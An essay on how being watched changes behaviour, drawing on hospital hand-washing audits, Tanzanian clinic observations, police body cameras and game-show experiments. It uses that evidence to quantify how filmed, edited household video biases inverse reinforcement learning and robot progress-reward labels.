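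Staff used 1.07 measures an hour in the week before the auditors came, and 1.48 an hour at dispensers out of the auditors' sight while they were in the hospital. Either the hospital was busier during the audit, or staff who knew auditors were there washed more often everywhere. If staff did wash more everywhere, comparing dispensers in and out of view understates the effect of being watched, because the audit also changed what staff did out of view. Similarly, after a memo told paramedics at one service about a coming audit, the rate of incomplete reports fell by 20 per cent, according to Gokul and her colleague, although nobody stood beside the paramedics while they wrote.

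The gap between open and secret observation also seems to have grown. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect* puts it at 7 to 16 percentage points in studies before 2009, and at 30 to 34 points after "Five Moments for Hand Hygiene", a list of when staff should clean their hands, became the standard that year. The clearer rule may make it easier to know what an auditor wants to see, or the stricter rule may add occasions that staff overlook when alone. There are only a few studies from each period, so differences between hospitals could also be responsible. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* reports that the effect is influenced by many occasions to observe, low initial compliance, and ease of complying, which all describe something people could easily do but often don't bother to.

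### Tanzanian clinics and how the effect fades

Hospital auditors usually make short visits, so hand-washing studies show little about what happens when the watcher stays. Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu studied this in the Arusha region of Tanzania, where a doctor on their team sat in on other doctors' consultations with a checklist of the questions and examinations that national protocol requires. To measure unwatched conduct, they asked patients who had just left the consulting room what the doctor had done, including patients the doctor had seen before the team arrived. For consultations the team had also observed, patient and observer agreed on about 70 per cent of items, according to Gokul.

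Leonard and Masatu (2006) report in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* that the quality of doctors' consultations was steady before the observing team arrived and then rose by 13 percentage points. It fell steadily afterwards, and was close to its starting level between the tenth and fifteenth observed consultations. In *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (2008), they give the rise as about 10 points, from a level at which the average doctor did about half of what protocol recommends. The samples are small, with the before-and-after comparison based on 320 patients at 11 clinics, where the team observed 12 doctors.

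The design's most useful feature is its comparison group, doctors at some clinics whom the team never observed. The quality of their care didn't change significantly when the team arrived, so the effect came from having a fellow doctor in the room rather than from knowing that researchers were in the building. At the hospital, by contrast, hand washing seems to have risen out of the auditors' sight. A hospital employee who knows that auditors are walking about might meet one at any moment, but a Tanzanian doctor whose door stayed shut didn't have that worry.

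Doctors differ widely in how much they react to being watched. In a larger dataset, covering 80 doctors and over 1,100 observed consultations, Leonard and Masatu found that doctors in government clinics and other clinics run from a distant head office changed the most. They did about 20 percentage points more of the required physical examinations when the team first arrived than ten consultations later. Doctors in clinics with local control over hiring and pay barely changed how they examined patients, though they did ask more questions at first. Leonard and Masatu argue that these doctors already worked near their best, perhaps because someone with the power to act on poor work was always close by. An observer effect of zero can therefore mean that the watched conduct is what the person ordinarily does, or that the person always feels watched.

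Most doctors ordered more laboratory tests when observed, but doctors in one organisation ordered fewer. The research team had already wondered why that organisation tested patients whose symptoms gave no reason for it. The head of one of its clinics later explained that the organisation had asked doctors to test more, to catch undetected conditions in people who rarely saw a doctor. Patients paid for the tests. Leonard and Masatu don't accuse anyone of dishonesty, but they conclude that the doctors were uncomfortable with the policy when they considered how a colleague would see it. A researcher who assumed that observation always makes people do more would have corrected these doctors' figures in the wrong direction.

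Suppose an effect starts at 10 points and falls evenly to zero over 12 consultations. The average is then 5 points too high over those 12 consultations, but only a little over 1 point too high over the first 50. A researcher with a long record can therefore almost ignore an effect that would be nearly at full strength in a single short visit. However, the doctors had reasons to relax, since the observer was passive and gave no feedback, and the team had told them that the research would not affect them. There is no obvious reason for the effect to disappear when the observer keeps assessing people's work. In a four-year study in São Paulo, nurses still washed their hands far more often in front of human observers.

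A World Bank blog post on measuring observer effects describes an education trial with two groups of comparison schools, one with observers and one without. Pupils' test scores were identical in both groups, but the researchers found strong observer effects on teachers' behaviour. They concluded that judging the programme by classroom conduct would have been completely misleading. The teachers appear to have taught differently while observers were present without their pupils learning any more, which is a reason to measure the results of watched conduct as well as the conduct itself.

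### At home

Very few studies measure how households behave both when watched and when unwatched. In one, researchers in the Indian state of Orissa wanted to know whether people used newly available latrines, so they hid a small device that recorded each time a latrine door opened. Households with a latrine used it 2.11 times in a morning and 0.53 times in an afternoon. To check the device, the researchers then sent an observer to stand outside some of the latrines for five hours. Gokul and her colleague report that, with the observer there, use rose to 2.71 times in the morning and 1.03 in the afternoon. Use over the two periods together increased by about 40 per cent, even though using a latrine is a very private act.

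The device recorded more openings of the latrine door when an observer was present, even though the observer saw only who went in and came out. Anyone who inferred from the watched afternoons how much these families preferred a latrine to a field would have overestimated it considerably. But the device counts only door openings, and a family might open the door more often when a stranger is standing beside it without using the latrine more.

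Research on speech to infants comes closer to ordinary home video. *Day by day, hour by hour* (Bergelson et al., 2019) compared an hour-long video with a daylong audio recording for each of 44 infants, at six and seven months old. The audio contained about ten times as much time with the infant awake but only two to four times as many nouns, so people in the videos used nouns two and a half to five times as often. The videos also had relatively more questions and fewer statements. They resembled the busiest hours of the audio recordings more than the typical ones.

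Part of this difference comes from when the recordings were made, rather than from being watched. Researchers film when the baby is awake and somebody is there to play with it, whereas an all-day recorder also picks up the hours when a parent is cooking or answering emails. The parents knew about the audio recorder too, so neither recording shows how they talk when nobody is recording them. The study does show that a short video gives a poor estimate of how a household talks to its baby over a day, whether the parent was performing or had merely chosen a good moment. A model that learns from such videos will overestimate how much of the day a parent spends talking to the baby.

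### Risk and cooperation in front of an audience

Most of the conduct described so far, such as handwashing, has a direction that audiences approve of. Decisions about money are different, because an audience might admire either boldness or prudence. In *Risky Choice in the Limelight*, Baltussen, van den Assem and van Dolder (2016) ran two experiments based on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which a contestant repeatedly chooses between an unknown prize and a sure amount of money. Some participants played anonymously at a computer in an ordinary laboratory, while others played in a simulated studio with a host, a live audience and video cameras.

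In both experiments, people took substantially fewer risks in the studio. But whether or not anyone was watching, they took more risk when the game had gone either much worse or much better than they had expected, according to a summary from the University of Nottingham (2015). So an audience can change how much risk people accept without changing how they respond to events. If that holds more widely, video made for an audience may be a better guide to how people's choices change with circumstances than to how strongly they want something. However, two laboratory experiments based on one game are weak support for so general a rule.

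Dennie van Dolder, one of the three researchers, also studied real game shows. In *Game Shows, Gambles, and Economic Behavior* (van Dolder, 2014), he and his co-authors examine the British show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose privately whether to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. Contestants chose to split 53 per cent of the time, about as often as people do in laboratory experiments with far smaller sums. Television viewers may therefore make little difference to this choice, but the contestants also differed from laboratory participants in age, experience and what they stood to win, and the effects of these differences may have cancelled out. Van Dolder suggests that contestants might fight harder in another show, where teams argued over who deserved the biggest share, because they don't want to look weak on television. A practitioner has to know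 what an audience admires to guess the direction of its effect.

### Police body cameras

Police departments around the world have bought body-worn cameras, partly in the hope that officers will use less force when they know they are being filmed. Two randomised trials in the United States had very different results. In Rialto, a small city in California, researchers randomly assigned 988 police shifts over a year to be worked with or without cameras. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) reports that force was about twice as likely on the shifts without cameras. Complaints from the public fell from 0.7 per 1,000 contacts before the trial to 0.07 during it.

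*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) covered 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, some of whom received cameras. The effects on use of force and civilian complaints were very small and not statistically significant.

Chance is a large part of the explanation. The Rialto result on force rests on 25 incidents, 17 on shifts without cameras and 8 on shifts with them. If cameras had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still have come up about one time in nine. The fall in complaints is too steep to attribute to chance so easily, but it compares one year with another, and a police force can change for other reasons. One of the researchers, Tony Farrar, was also Rialto's police chief, so officers who knew he was running the experiment had good reason to think that somebody would look at the footage.

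The cities' starting points also differed. Washington's police had spent years reforming their rules on force, including under a 2001 agreement with the federal government. If officers there already behaved much as they would with a camera running, as the best Tanzanian doctors did with an observer in the room, cameras would have changed little. Contamination is also possible, because officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, so both groups may have felt watched. But this alone can't explain why the cities' results differed. In Rialto the same officers worked with and without cameras, which should also have narrowed the measured difference there.

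The rules about recording probably matter as well. Ariel and colleagues later pooled ten trials and found that use of force fell where officers followed the instructions on when to record, and rose where they chose for themselves. Whether officers followed the instructions was not randomized, so the places where they did may differ in other ways. Still, an officer who decides when to record controls what the audience sees, as a vlogger always does.

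### Cameras in research, including wearable ones

Police cameras exist to hold the wearer to account, whereas most researchers who film people only want to see what they do. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 studies with 2,586 participants, mostly in medical settings. The cameras seemed to change behaviour in five of the studies but not in the other 23. In a pooled estimate from nine studies that asked people directly, 15 per cent of participants changed their behaviour because of the camera, with a plausible range of 8 to 23 per cent. Across seven studies, 48 per cent noticed the camera and 19 per cent had concerns about it.

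The 15 per cent figure is the share of people who changed their behaviour, and it doesn't measure how much they changed. If 15 people in 100 went from wiping the counter half the time to always wiping it, the group's average rate would rise by only 7.5 percentage points. Nearly all the evidence also comes from asking participants, which misses anyone who changed without realising it or didn't like to admit it. The studies varied widely, and none scored above six on a nine-point quality scale. Herath and colleagues compare their estimate with a figure of 42.2 per cent for people observed in person, but that figure comes from objective counts of behaviour such as hand washing, so the gap may be due more to how behaviour was measured than to whether a person or a camera was watching.

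Only six of the studies measured reactions objectively. Being recorded changed how long doctors took over colonoscopies and how fast people completed a visual search task. Two studies of hand hygiene disagreed. Nurses made no fewer technical errors when putting on protective clothing, another case where skill rather than willingness may set the limit. Herath and colleagues also count a study of blinking among those that found no reaction, although its title includes the words "Awareness that one's blinks are being counted alters blink behavior". The likeliest explanation is that the camera alone had little effect and being told what it was for had more.

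Evidence about wearable cameras is limited. Herath and colleagues found four studies that used cameras smaller than 10 centimetres, and none reported any influence on performance, comfort or behaviour. In one, hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated newborn babies. Someone resuscitating an infant has little attention to spare for the glasses, so the result may not apply to routine tasks such as folding towels. People wearing a small camera also still have an audience, even if they have one less reminder of it.

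Six of the studies, including one of teenagers driving cars fitted with recording equipment, found that people became more comfortable or reacted less the longer they spent in front of the camera. The evidence is again what participants said, such as that they forgot the camera was there. Gokul and her colleague also heard from education researchers that teachers return to their normal practice within a day or so of a camera's arrival. These reports fit the Tanzanian pattern, and they are why researchers often let people get used to a camera before recording footage they mean to use. But a vlogger who is at ease with the camera may still be thinking of her audience and tidy the shelf behind her.

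### Guessing the effect in home video

Being watched changes conduct most when people know what the watcher wants to see, can easily do it, usually don't bother, and care about the watcher's opinion. Hand washing in front of an auditor meets all four conditions. Being watched has little or no effect when people already do their best or when skill limits the result, as with estimating a baby's weight. The effect fades once people learn that the watcher won't offer an opinion, as the Tanzanian doctors did over a dozen consultations.

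Wiping a kitchen counter for an online channel resembles hand washing, because everyone knows that viewers prefer a clean counter, wiping takes seconds, and many people skip it when alone. The way the woman wrings out the cloth resembles the obstetricians' estimates, since she does it much the same way whoever is looking. Her choice of supper may be closer to the game show, where the direction of the effect depends on the audience. Followers of a thrift channel would pull her towards different meals than followers of a baking channel would. A practitioner should therefore estimate the effect separately for each action or choice in a video, because a single figure would be too large for some and too small for others.

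When nobody has measured the unwatched conduct, odds ratios from comparable studies give at least a range. In the intensive care unit where compliance rose from 47 to 55 per cent, observation multiplied the odds by about 1.4. Among the paediatricians, it multiplied the odds of withholding an unnecessary antibiotic by about 4.2, though that figure is probably too high. If complete, unselected recordings show a woman wiping her counter on 80 per cent of evenings (odds of 4 to 1), dividing the odds by 1.4 gives an unwatched rate of about 74 per cent, and dividing by 4.2 gives about 49 per cent. That range is wide, and the same ratio determines the error in any reward a researcher infers from her conduct. But reporting the range is more honest than taking the 80 per cent at face value, and it helps the researcher judge how useful data from a few unwatched evenings would be.

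The range is less reliable for homes for two reasons. Most people in the source studies were professionals with a written standard to meet and an employer who cared about it. A household has no protocol for counters, so viewers' expectations are looser and may influence conduct less. On the other hand, nurses couldn't edit the hospital counts, so the odds ratios cover only the change in conduct while the camera runs and leave out the effects of selection and editing. A researcher who applies them to an edited channel will correct too little.

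The Tanzanian figures on how the effect of being watched fades suit a family that leaves a camera running in the kitchen for a month and hears nothing back, but they suit a lifestyle channel badly because its viewers respond to every upload. Somebody paid to record housework is in a similar position to the hospital staff if a reviewer can reject her clips. She will probably stop noticing the camera on her head after a few sessions but keep cleaning with the reviewer in mind for as long as the work lasts.

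## Calculating the error in the inferred goal

An odds ratio like those from the hospital wards can be converted into an error in the inferred reward. Under the choice rule, the difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds that a person picks one over the other. If being watched multiplies the odds of wiping a counter by 1.4, a learning algorithm that ignores the audience overestimates the value of wiping by ln 1.4, or about 0.34. If being watched multiplies the odds by 4.2, the overestimate is about 1.4. Whether this error matters depends on how much the person cares about the counter when no one is watching.

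### An audience term

Let v be the value a person privately places on option A over option B, and let r be the value to her of being seen choosing A rather than B. Alone, she chooses according to v. In front of an audience, she chooses according to v + r:

P(A, unwatched) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

P(A, watched) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + r)))

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as they would in isolation. An algorithm built on that assumption fits the unwatched formula to all footage. On watched footage, its estimate of v is actually v + r, so its error is exactly r. This error is negative for anything the woman with the kitchen would rather not do on camera.

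Economists have used terms of this kind for decades. Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, modelled people who care about consumption and social status. Status depends on what others believe about a person's predispositions, which they cannot see and must infer from her actions. His main result is that many people conform to one rigid standard of behaviour despite differing private tastes, but only when they care enough about status.

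Strong conformity causes more error than the formula suggests. Suppose the woman with the kitchen has a v of −3 for a spotless oven and her neighbour has a v of +1. If r is the same for both, the difference of 4 still shows in how often each of them scrubs the oven on camera. But if both conform to one standard, both film spotless ovens every time, and no amount of footage will show that the woman would happily live with grease.

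Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, spell out what the audience contributes. In their model, a person who does an amount a of some public-spirited act receives

(v_a + v_y · y) · a − C(a) + x · (g_a · E[v_a] − g_y · E[v_y])

The part before x is the direct benefit. She values the act itself at v_a and money at v_y, the act pays y per unit, and C(a) is its cost to her. The rest is reputation. E[v_a] and E[v_y] are observers' estimates of her public spirit and her greed, given what she did and what it paid. The weights g_a and g_y measure how much she wants to look public-spirited and to avoid looking greedy, respectively. The factor x is visibility, which covers the chance that anybody sees the act, how many people hear about it and how long a record of it lasts. Posting a video raises all three. If y and x are both zero, only the value of the act minus its cost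 remains, which corresponds to v. The payment and the reputation together make up r.

Bénabou and Tirole's main result is that payment creates doubt about why somebody did a good deed. That doubt makes the deed less valuable to the person's reputation, so paying for good deeds may lead people to do fewer of them. Publicity generally encourages good deeds, but if some people care more about their image than others, it also makes observers suspect that a good deed was for show. A viewer who thinks "she only scrubbed that for the camera" is already subtracting some r, which the standard algorithm doesn't do.

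Experiments support the idea that people want to be seen in a certain way. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) studies the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide a prize with another. Many people give away exactly half. A concern for fairness could explain the even splits, but Andreoni and Bernheim note that it does not explain why few people give slightly less than half, or why the number of even splits depends on whether others can observe the choice. Their theory explains these patterns by also assuming that people like others to think them fair, and new experiments confirmed further predictions of the theory.

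The gap below one half suggests that r may jump at a recognisable standard instead of rising smoothly. A nearly clean counter might earn a vlogger little more approval than a dirty one, in which case her footage would contain few half-cleaned counters even if most of her evenings end with one. These economists' work supports including r in the formula, but none of them studied household video, so it doesn't show how large r is in a kitchen.

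### The kitchen with numbers

As an invented example, suppose the woman's private value v of a thorough clean over a quick wipe is −1, because she would rather have the evening free, and the value r of being seen doing the thorough clean is +2. When nobody is watching, she cleans thoroughly 27 per cent of the time, since 1 / (1 + exp(1)) is 0.27. On camera, v + r is +1, and she cleans thoroughly 73 per cent of the time. An algorithm given only the evenings on camera takes the logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, and estimates her private value at +1 instead of −1.

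Adding some unwatched footage helps less than one might hope. If 80 per cent of the clips are watched, she cleans thoroughly in about 64 per cent of them, and the estimate is +0.57. The estimate falls to zero only when half the clips are unwatched, and is negative only when more than half are. In the earlier example of sorting search results, three-quarters of the videos that passed the test for friends and family were made for strangers. Even if the other quarter counted as unwatched, the estimate would be +0.47.

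The table shows how quickly extra footage makes the wrong answer look certain. It gives the range that would contain the estimate 95 per cent of the time if each clip recorded a separate evening. The true value is −1 throughout.

| Number of clips | All watched | 80 per cent watched |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.16 to 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.996 to 1.004 | 0.565 to 0.574 |

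With a hundred clips, the range already excludes the true value, −1. The uncertainty shrinks tenfold each time the number of clips grows a hundredfold, but the estimate stays 2 away from −1 in one column and 1.57 away in the other. Checking only whether the estimate has converged would therefore not reveal the error.

The error can also grow when a machine acts on it. A robot that copied the watched footage would clean thoroughly on 73 evenings out of 100. A robot that maximised the inferred reward would do so every evening, because the inferred reward of +1 is greater than zero. By her private values, the copying robot would leave her worse off by an average of 0.73 an evening than if it always did the quick wipe, and the maximising robot would leave her worse off by 1. This assumes that she would dislike the thorough clean whoever did it, perhaps because it keeps her out of the kitchen.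 If she only dislikes the effort, she might welcome a robot doing it for her. Bénabou and Tirole keep the cost of an act separate from its value, but an observer can infer only the difference between them from her choices.

### When a wrong model still finds the right choice

A model of choice that leaves out the audience is wrong in a specific way, and mathematicians can work out which kinds of error matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an algorithm that assumes one rule of choice while the person follows another. They suppose that the algorithm has unlimited data, so more footage can't fix the errors they find.

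For the choice rule used here, they prove that the algorithm correctly identifies the best behaviour as long as, in every situation, the person takes the action that is best for her more often than any other. The kitchen example doesn't meet this condition, because the quick wipe is best for her but she chooses it only 27 per cent of the time on camera. If r were +0.5 instead of +2, she would clean thoroughly in 38 per cent of the watched clips. The algorithm would then estimate −0.5, half the true strength of her preference, but it would still conclude that she prefers the quick wipe. With two options, the audience reverses the conclusion only when r has the opposite sign from v and is larger in magnitude.

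A researcher often needs the complete ranking of possible behaviours, because a robot may be unable to carry out the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred ranking stays correct under only one kind of error, a wrong assumption about how reliably the person picks the better option. An audience therefore doesn't distort the ranking if it only makes the person more consistent, but it usually does if it favours some options over others.

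Suppose the woman can also leave the counter alone, and give her invented private values of 0 for a quick wipe, −0.5 for leaving it and −1 for a thorough clean. If being seen adds 1 to the quick wipe, 1.5 to the thorough clean and nothing to leaving it, the totals are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The quick wipe still ranks first, but the thorough clean now ranks above leaving the counter alone. A robot that acted on these totals and couldn't do the quick wipe would scrub the counter against her wishes.

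Some algorithms assume that people always choose the best option. Skalse and Abate show that these algorithms tolerate no error, so switching to this stricter model of choice would not correct for the effect of an audience. They classify an inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, and leave the size of the error to later work. To calculate that size, a practitioner needs an estimate of r.

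### Why conduct alone can't separate v from r

Watching all of a woman's videos would reveal only the sum v + r. A private value of −1 with an audience value of +2 gives 73 per cent thorough cleans, and so does a private value of +1 with no audience value. So does a private value of +3 with an audience value of −2, which would describe a woman who loves scrubbing but suspects that her viewers find it dull.

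Both terms seem to have changed at once when Switzerland introduced postal voting. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by Patricia Funk showing that overall turnout did not rise, and that it fell in small communities. Probably v rose because voting took less effort, while r fell because neighbours could no longer see who voted. An analyst with only the turnout figures might instead conclude that the trip to the polling station had never put anyone off.

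*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It divides an account of a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

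Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't work here. Three absurd accounts of the woman in her kitchen are about as simple as any account can be. She may want nothing and clean by reflex. She may want to make exactly the movements she makes and be perfectly rational. Or she may want to avoid exactly those movements and be perfectly irrational, so that she always does what she likes least. Even a sensible account has an equally simple opposite, in which her wants and her planner are both reversed.

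The argument depends on a reasonable choice of the programming language used to measure simplicity. It also depends on the conjecture that sensible accounts are more complicated than absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann defend with qualitative arguments. The kitchen problem arises without either assumption, because a researcher there has already accepted the choice rule, which rules out the absurd accounts, and still can't divide the sum.

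Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the researcher must add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about a person's wants or rationality that no observation of her behaviour can supply. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them. When a person has an audience, it is natural to assume that v stays the same on and off camera and that r is zero when nobody is watching. Under those assumptions, the researcher can estimate r by comparing her watched and unwatched behaviour, which the next section discusses.

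Either assumption could be wrong. Bénabou and Tirole's model also applies to self-image, where the person is her own audience. They cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to learn how their decisions affected others. Many who had seemed altruistic chose ignorance and then acted selfishly, which suggests that self-image matters. Someone who cleans alone may also be trying to think well of herself. That motive is part of her private objective, but it means that v does not measure only how much she likes a clean counter.

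### Activities that nobody films

So far every evening has had the same chance of ending up in the data. Once people choose what to post, the estimate picks up a further error. Let f_A and f_B be the shares of evenings with A and with B that end up as footage. The odds in the footage equal the odds in life multiplied by f_A / f_B, so the algorithm's estimate becomes

v + r + ln(f_A / f_B)

Suppose the woman has forgotten about a fixed camera, so r is zero and she cleans as she would alone. Later she posts half of the thorough cleans and one in twenty of the quick wipes. The ratio of these two rates is 10, ln 10 is 2.3, and the estimate is −1 + 2.3, or +1.3. This estimate is further from the truth than the one in the example where she performed for viewers, even though the camera did not change how she cleaned.

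If the researcher knows the posting rates, reweighting removes this error. Each posted thorough clean stands for two evenings and each posted quick wipe for twenty, so counting the clips that many times restores the original proportions. The estimate becomes less precise, however, because it depends heavily on a few clips. If she posted one quick wipe in a thousand, a single odd clip would count as a thousand evenings. Reweighting also does not change r, because the clips still show watched conduct.

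Reweighting the clips can't correct for behaviour that is never posted. If the woman leaves a pan to soak on, say, four evenings in ten but never posts it, there are no clips of it to scale up to 40 per cent. The algorithm also won't detect that anything is missing. Skalse and Abate remark that most sensible algorithms will treat an action that never appears as possible but unlikely. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 clips in which she washes the pan at once, and adds one imaginary clip of each kind to keep the logarithm finite. The estimated value of soaking the pan over washing it is then about −6.9, against a true value of about −0.4, so the algorithm infers a strong dislike of soaking where she has only a mild preference for washing. The only remedies are footage from another source or an assumption about what she does when she isn't filming.

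### Labels from the order of frames

Progress models don't use the choice rule, but an audience can affect them through their labels, which developers commonly take from the clock because labelling every frame by hand would take too long. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, give the formula. For a successful recording that starts the task at time t0 and finishes it at time t1, the label at time t is

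(t − t0) / (t1 − t0)

A frame six minutes into a forty-minute cleaning session therefore gets a label of 0.15. Nie and colleagues first trained their model on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects, labeled this way.

The formula assumes that work gets done at a steady rate, but Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is often uneven. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the assumption carries over into the finished models. The researchers tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels for what the robot had achieved at each moment. When elapsed time did not match the state of the task, most of the models that score progress gave scores that followed elapsed time. Liang, Lin and colleagues add that a larger dataset does not remove an assumption built into its labels.

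Their test videos were records of robots at work. In a video edited for viewers, elapsed time depends on the editor.

### A forty-minute clean in sixty seconds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Saturday clean takes 40 minutes. The woman scrubs for 30, sorts things into cupboards for 8, and spends the last 2 arranging lemons in a bowl and folding a towel over the oven door. Scrubbing is dull to watch, so she cuts the film to 60 seconds, most of which show the lemons and the towel.

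| Stage | Real time | Share of real time | Screen time | Share of progress in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | 30 minutes | 75% | 10 seconds | 17% |
| Sorting | 8 minutes | 20% | 20 seconds | 33% |
| Arranging | 2 minutes | 5% | 30 seconds | 50% |

A model trained on the edited film learns that the kitchen is half clean when she picks up the first lemon. Per minute of actual work, the labels assign 45 times as much progress to arranging as to scrubbing. This error can occur even if she scrubbed exactly as she would have alone, because the labels still treat her guess about what viewers enjoy as a fact about cleaning.

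The order of shots can also make the progress labels wrong. If she opens with a three-second preview of the finished kitchen, the labels assign progress below 0.05 to the frames where the kitchen is cleanest.

How much harm this does depends on how engineers use the model. Nie and colleagues add the change in estimated progress at each step to a separate reward for completing the task. Skalse and Abate call this kind of adjustment potential shaping and list it among the changes that preserve the ranking of behaviours. So if the separate reward is right, the added reward for arranging lemons can't change which behaviour is best. It can still slow the robot's learning, because the robot gets that reward long before it learns to scrub.

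There is no such protection when engineers use the score by itself, for instance to choose between recordings. Suppose one robot scrubs for 30 minutes and stops, while another skips the scrubbing and only sorts and arranges. A model that credits each stage separately, in the proportions of the edited film, scores the scrubbing robot at 0.17 and the other at 0.83. With labels from the uncut recording, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.25. The uncut labels can be wrong too, since 30 minutes labelled as scrubbing may include five of staring out of the window, but they at least measure something she did.

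Cutting also harms inverse reinforcement learning, which needs to know what each action leads to. In the edited film, ten seconds of scrubbing turn a greasy oven into a clean one. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model of choice guarantees the right answer when the algorithm is wrong about what actions lead to. They expect small mistakes of this kind to do little damage, but the film makes scrubbing seem to work 180 times as fast as it does, which is a large mistake.

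### Other kinds of label

Several recent methods label progress differently, and some would reduce the effect of editing. Liang and colleagues' RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. It learns this from timestamps, so from the edited film it would learn that a kitchen with all the lemons still to arrange is thirty seconds from done, half the time the job takes. Other developers play successful recordings backwards, or repeat frames, to train a model to recognise that progress can fall or stall. That helps with setbacks, but the forward sections still run at the pace the editor set.

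Labels based on stages are more promising. For the SARM model, annotators mark the stages of a task, and the progress labels follow those stages. If each of the three stages in the kitchen counted for a third, scrubbing would rise from 17 to 33 per cent and arranging would fall from 50 to 33. But somebody still has to decide how much each stage counts, and an annotator who works from the edited film will probably list arranging as a stage because it takes up half the film.

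ProcVLM lists the remaining actions, then estimates progress from that list. It is the method most likely to leave out the ending, because a list based on the instruction "clean the kitchen" need not mention lemons. However, Liang and colleagues warn that a wrong list produces a smooth and plausible score for the wrong procedure. A model that has learned what cleaning involves from many films of this kind may well include the lemons.

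RoboReward gives a single grade from 1 to 5 at the end of a recording, so how long each stage lasted on screen hardly matters. But the grade depends largely on how the finished kitchen looks, and she spent the last two minutes on that. Other methods ask a person or a model which of two recordings is better, and the answer depends on what "better" means in the question. A judge asked which kitchen looks cleaner will choose the one with the lemons. If the question is which kitchen its owner would settle for on an ordinary evening, the judge has to guess at v, and may base that guess on films like hers.

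Nie and colleagues still use elapsed time for ordinary successful recordings, but they also mark the moments when a robot stalls, loses ground or recovers, and train the model to score those moments in the right order. Their robot recordings included failures, so they contained many such moments. A vlog's editor has usually cut the pauses and second attempts, so an annotator would need the uncut recording, if the woman has kept it.

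## Separating private aims from audience aims, and choosing which to learn

Footage of the same woman cleaning with and without an audience lets a researcher divide v + r into its parts. The audience's share is the difference between the two log-odds (logarithms of the odds):

r = ln(odds on camera) − ln(odds alone)

In the invented example, 73 per cent of cleans are thorough on camera, and 27 per cent are thorough when the person is alone. These rates give log-odds of +1 and −1, so r is 2.

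The researcher still has to assume that v is the same on and off camera and that r is zero when nobody is watching, and also has to compare similar evenings. If she films only on Saturdays, when the kitchen is dirtiest and she has the afternoon free, the difference will reflect the dirt and the free afternoon as well as the viewers. In that case, the researcher should compare filmed Saturdays with unfilmed ones.

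Being watched may also make her more careful without changing what she wants. In the choice rule, greater care multiplies every log-odds by the same positive number, which can turn −1 into −2 but never into +1. A change of sign is therefore good evidence of an audience motive, while a move from −1 to −2 could mean either that r is −1 or that she has become twice as consistent. Comparing several choices helps distinguish these explanations. More care would scale all the log-odds by the same factor, but a wish for approval should affect the counter, which viewers can see, more than the inside of the cupboard.

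### How much unwatched footage is enough

When a log-odds is estimated from n clips, and she makes the choice in a share p of them, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). With 20 unwatched clips and p at 0.27, the standard error is about 0.5. About 95 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall between about −2 and just below 0, so the researcher can barely tell that she prefers the quick wipe. With 100 clips, the standard error is about 0.23 and the range is −1.44 to −0.56.

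Watched footage can't make up for a shortage of unwatched footage. The standard error of r is about 0.5 with 10,000 watched clips and 20 unwatched ones, but 0.32 with only 100 of each.

A researcher who has a hundred unwatched clips of somebody can estimate v directly from them and doesn't need r. For people who appear only in watched footage, the researcher can estimate r from households that have both kinds of footage and subtract it. Suppose r averages 2 across those households but varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1. A neighbour who cleans thoroughly in 88 per cent of her films has a log-odds of 2, so the best guess for her v is 0. But her v could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +2, and data from more households would not narrow that range. The correction is much better for an average over many people than for any one of them. The Tanzanian doctors' uneven reactions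 to an observer suggest that such variation is normal.

Wrong labels cause a different kind of error. If 20 per cent of the clips labelled unwatched come from evenings when she knew somebody would see the result, she cleans thoroughly in 36 per cent of the clips with that label. The estimate of v is then −0.57 instead of −1, and the estimate of r falls from 2 to 1.57. She therefore seems keener on cleaning, and less concerned about her viewers, than she is.

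Chance causes more error than mislabelling with 20 clips, but less beyond about two dozen. With 100 clips, the 95 per cent range is −0.98 to −0.16, which just excludes the true value. At that point, checking labels is more useful than collecting more footage.

If the researcher knows the error rate e, they can undo its effect:

p alone = (p in the labelled clips − e × p on camera) / (1 − e)

Here that gives (0.361 − 0.2 × 0.731) / 0.8, or 0.27, the correct value. With 100 clips, the correction raises the standard error from 0.23 to about 0.31. A researcher who believed the error rate was 10 per cent would correct the estimate only partly, to −0.75.

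### Experiments that vary who can see a gift

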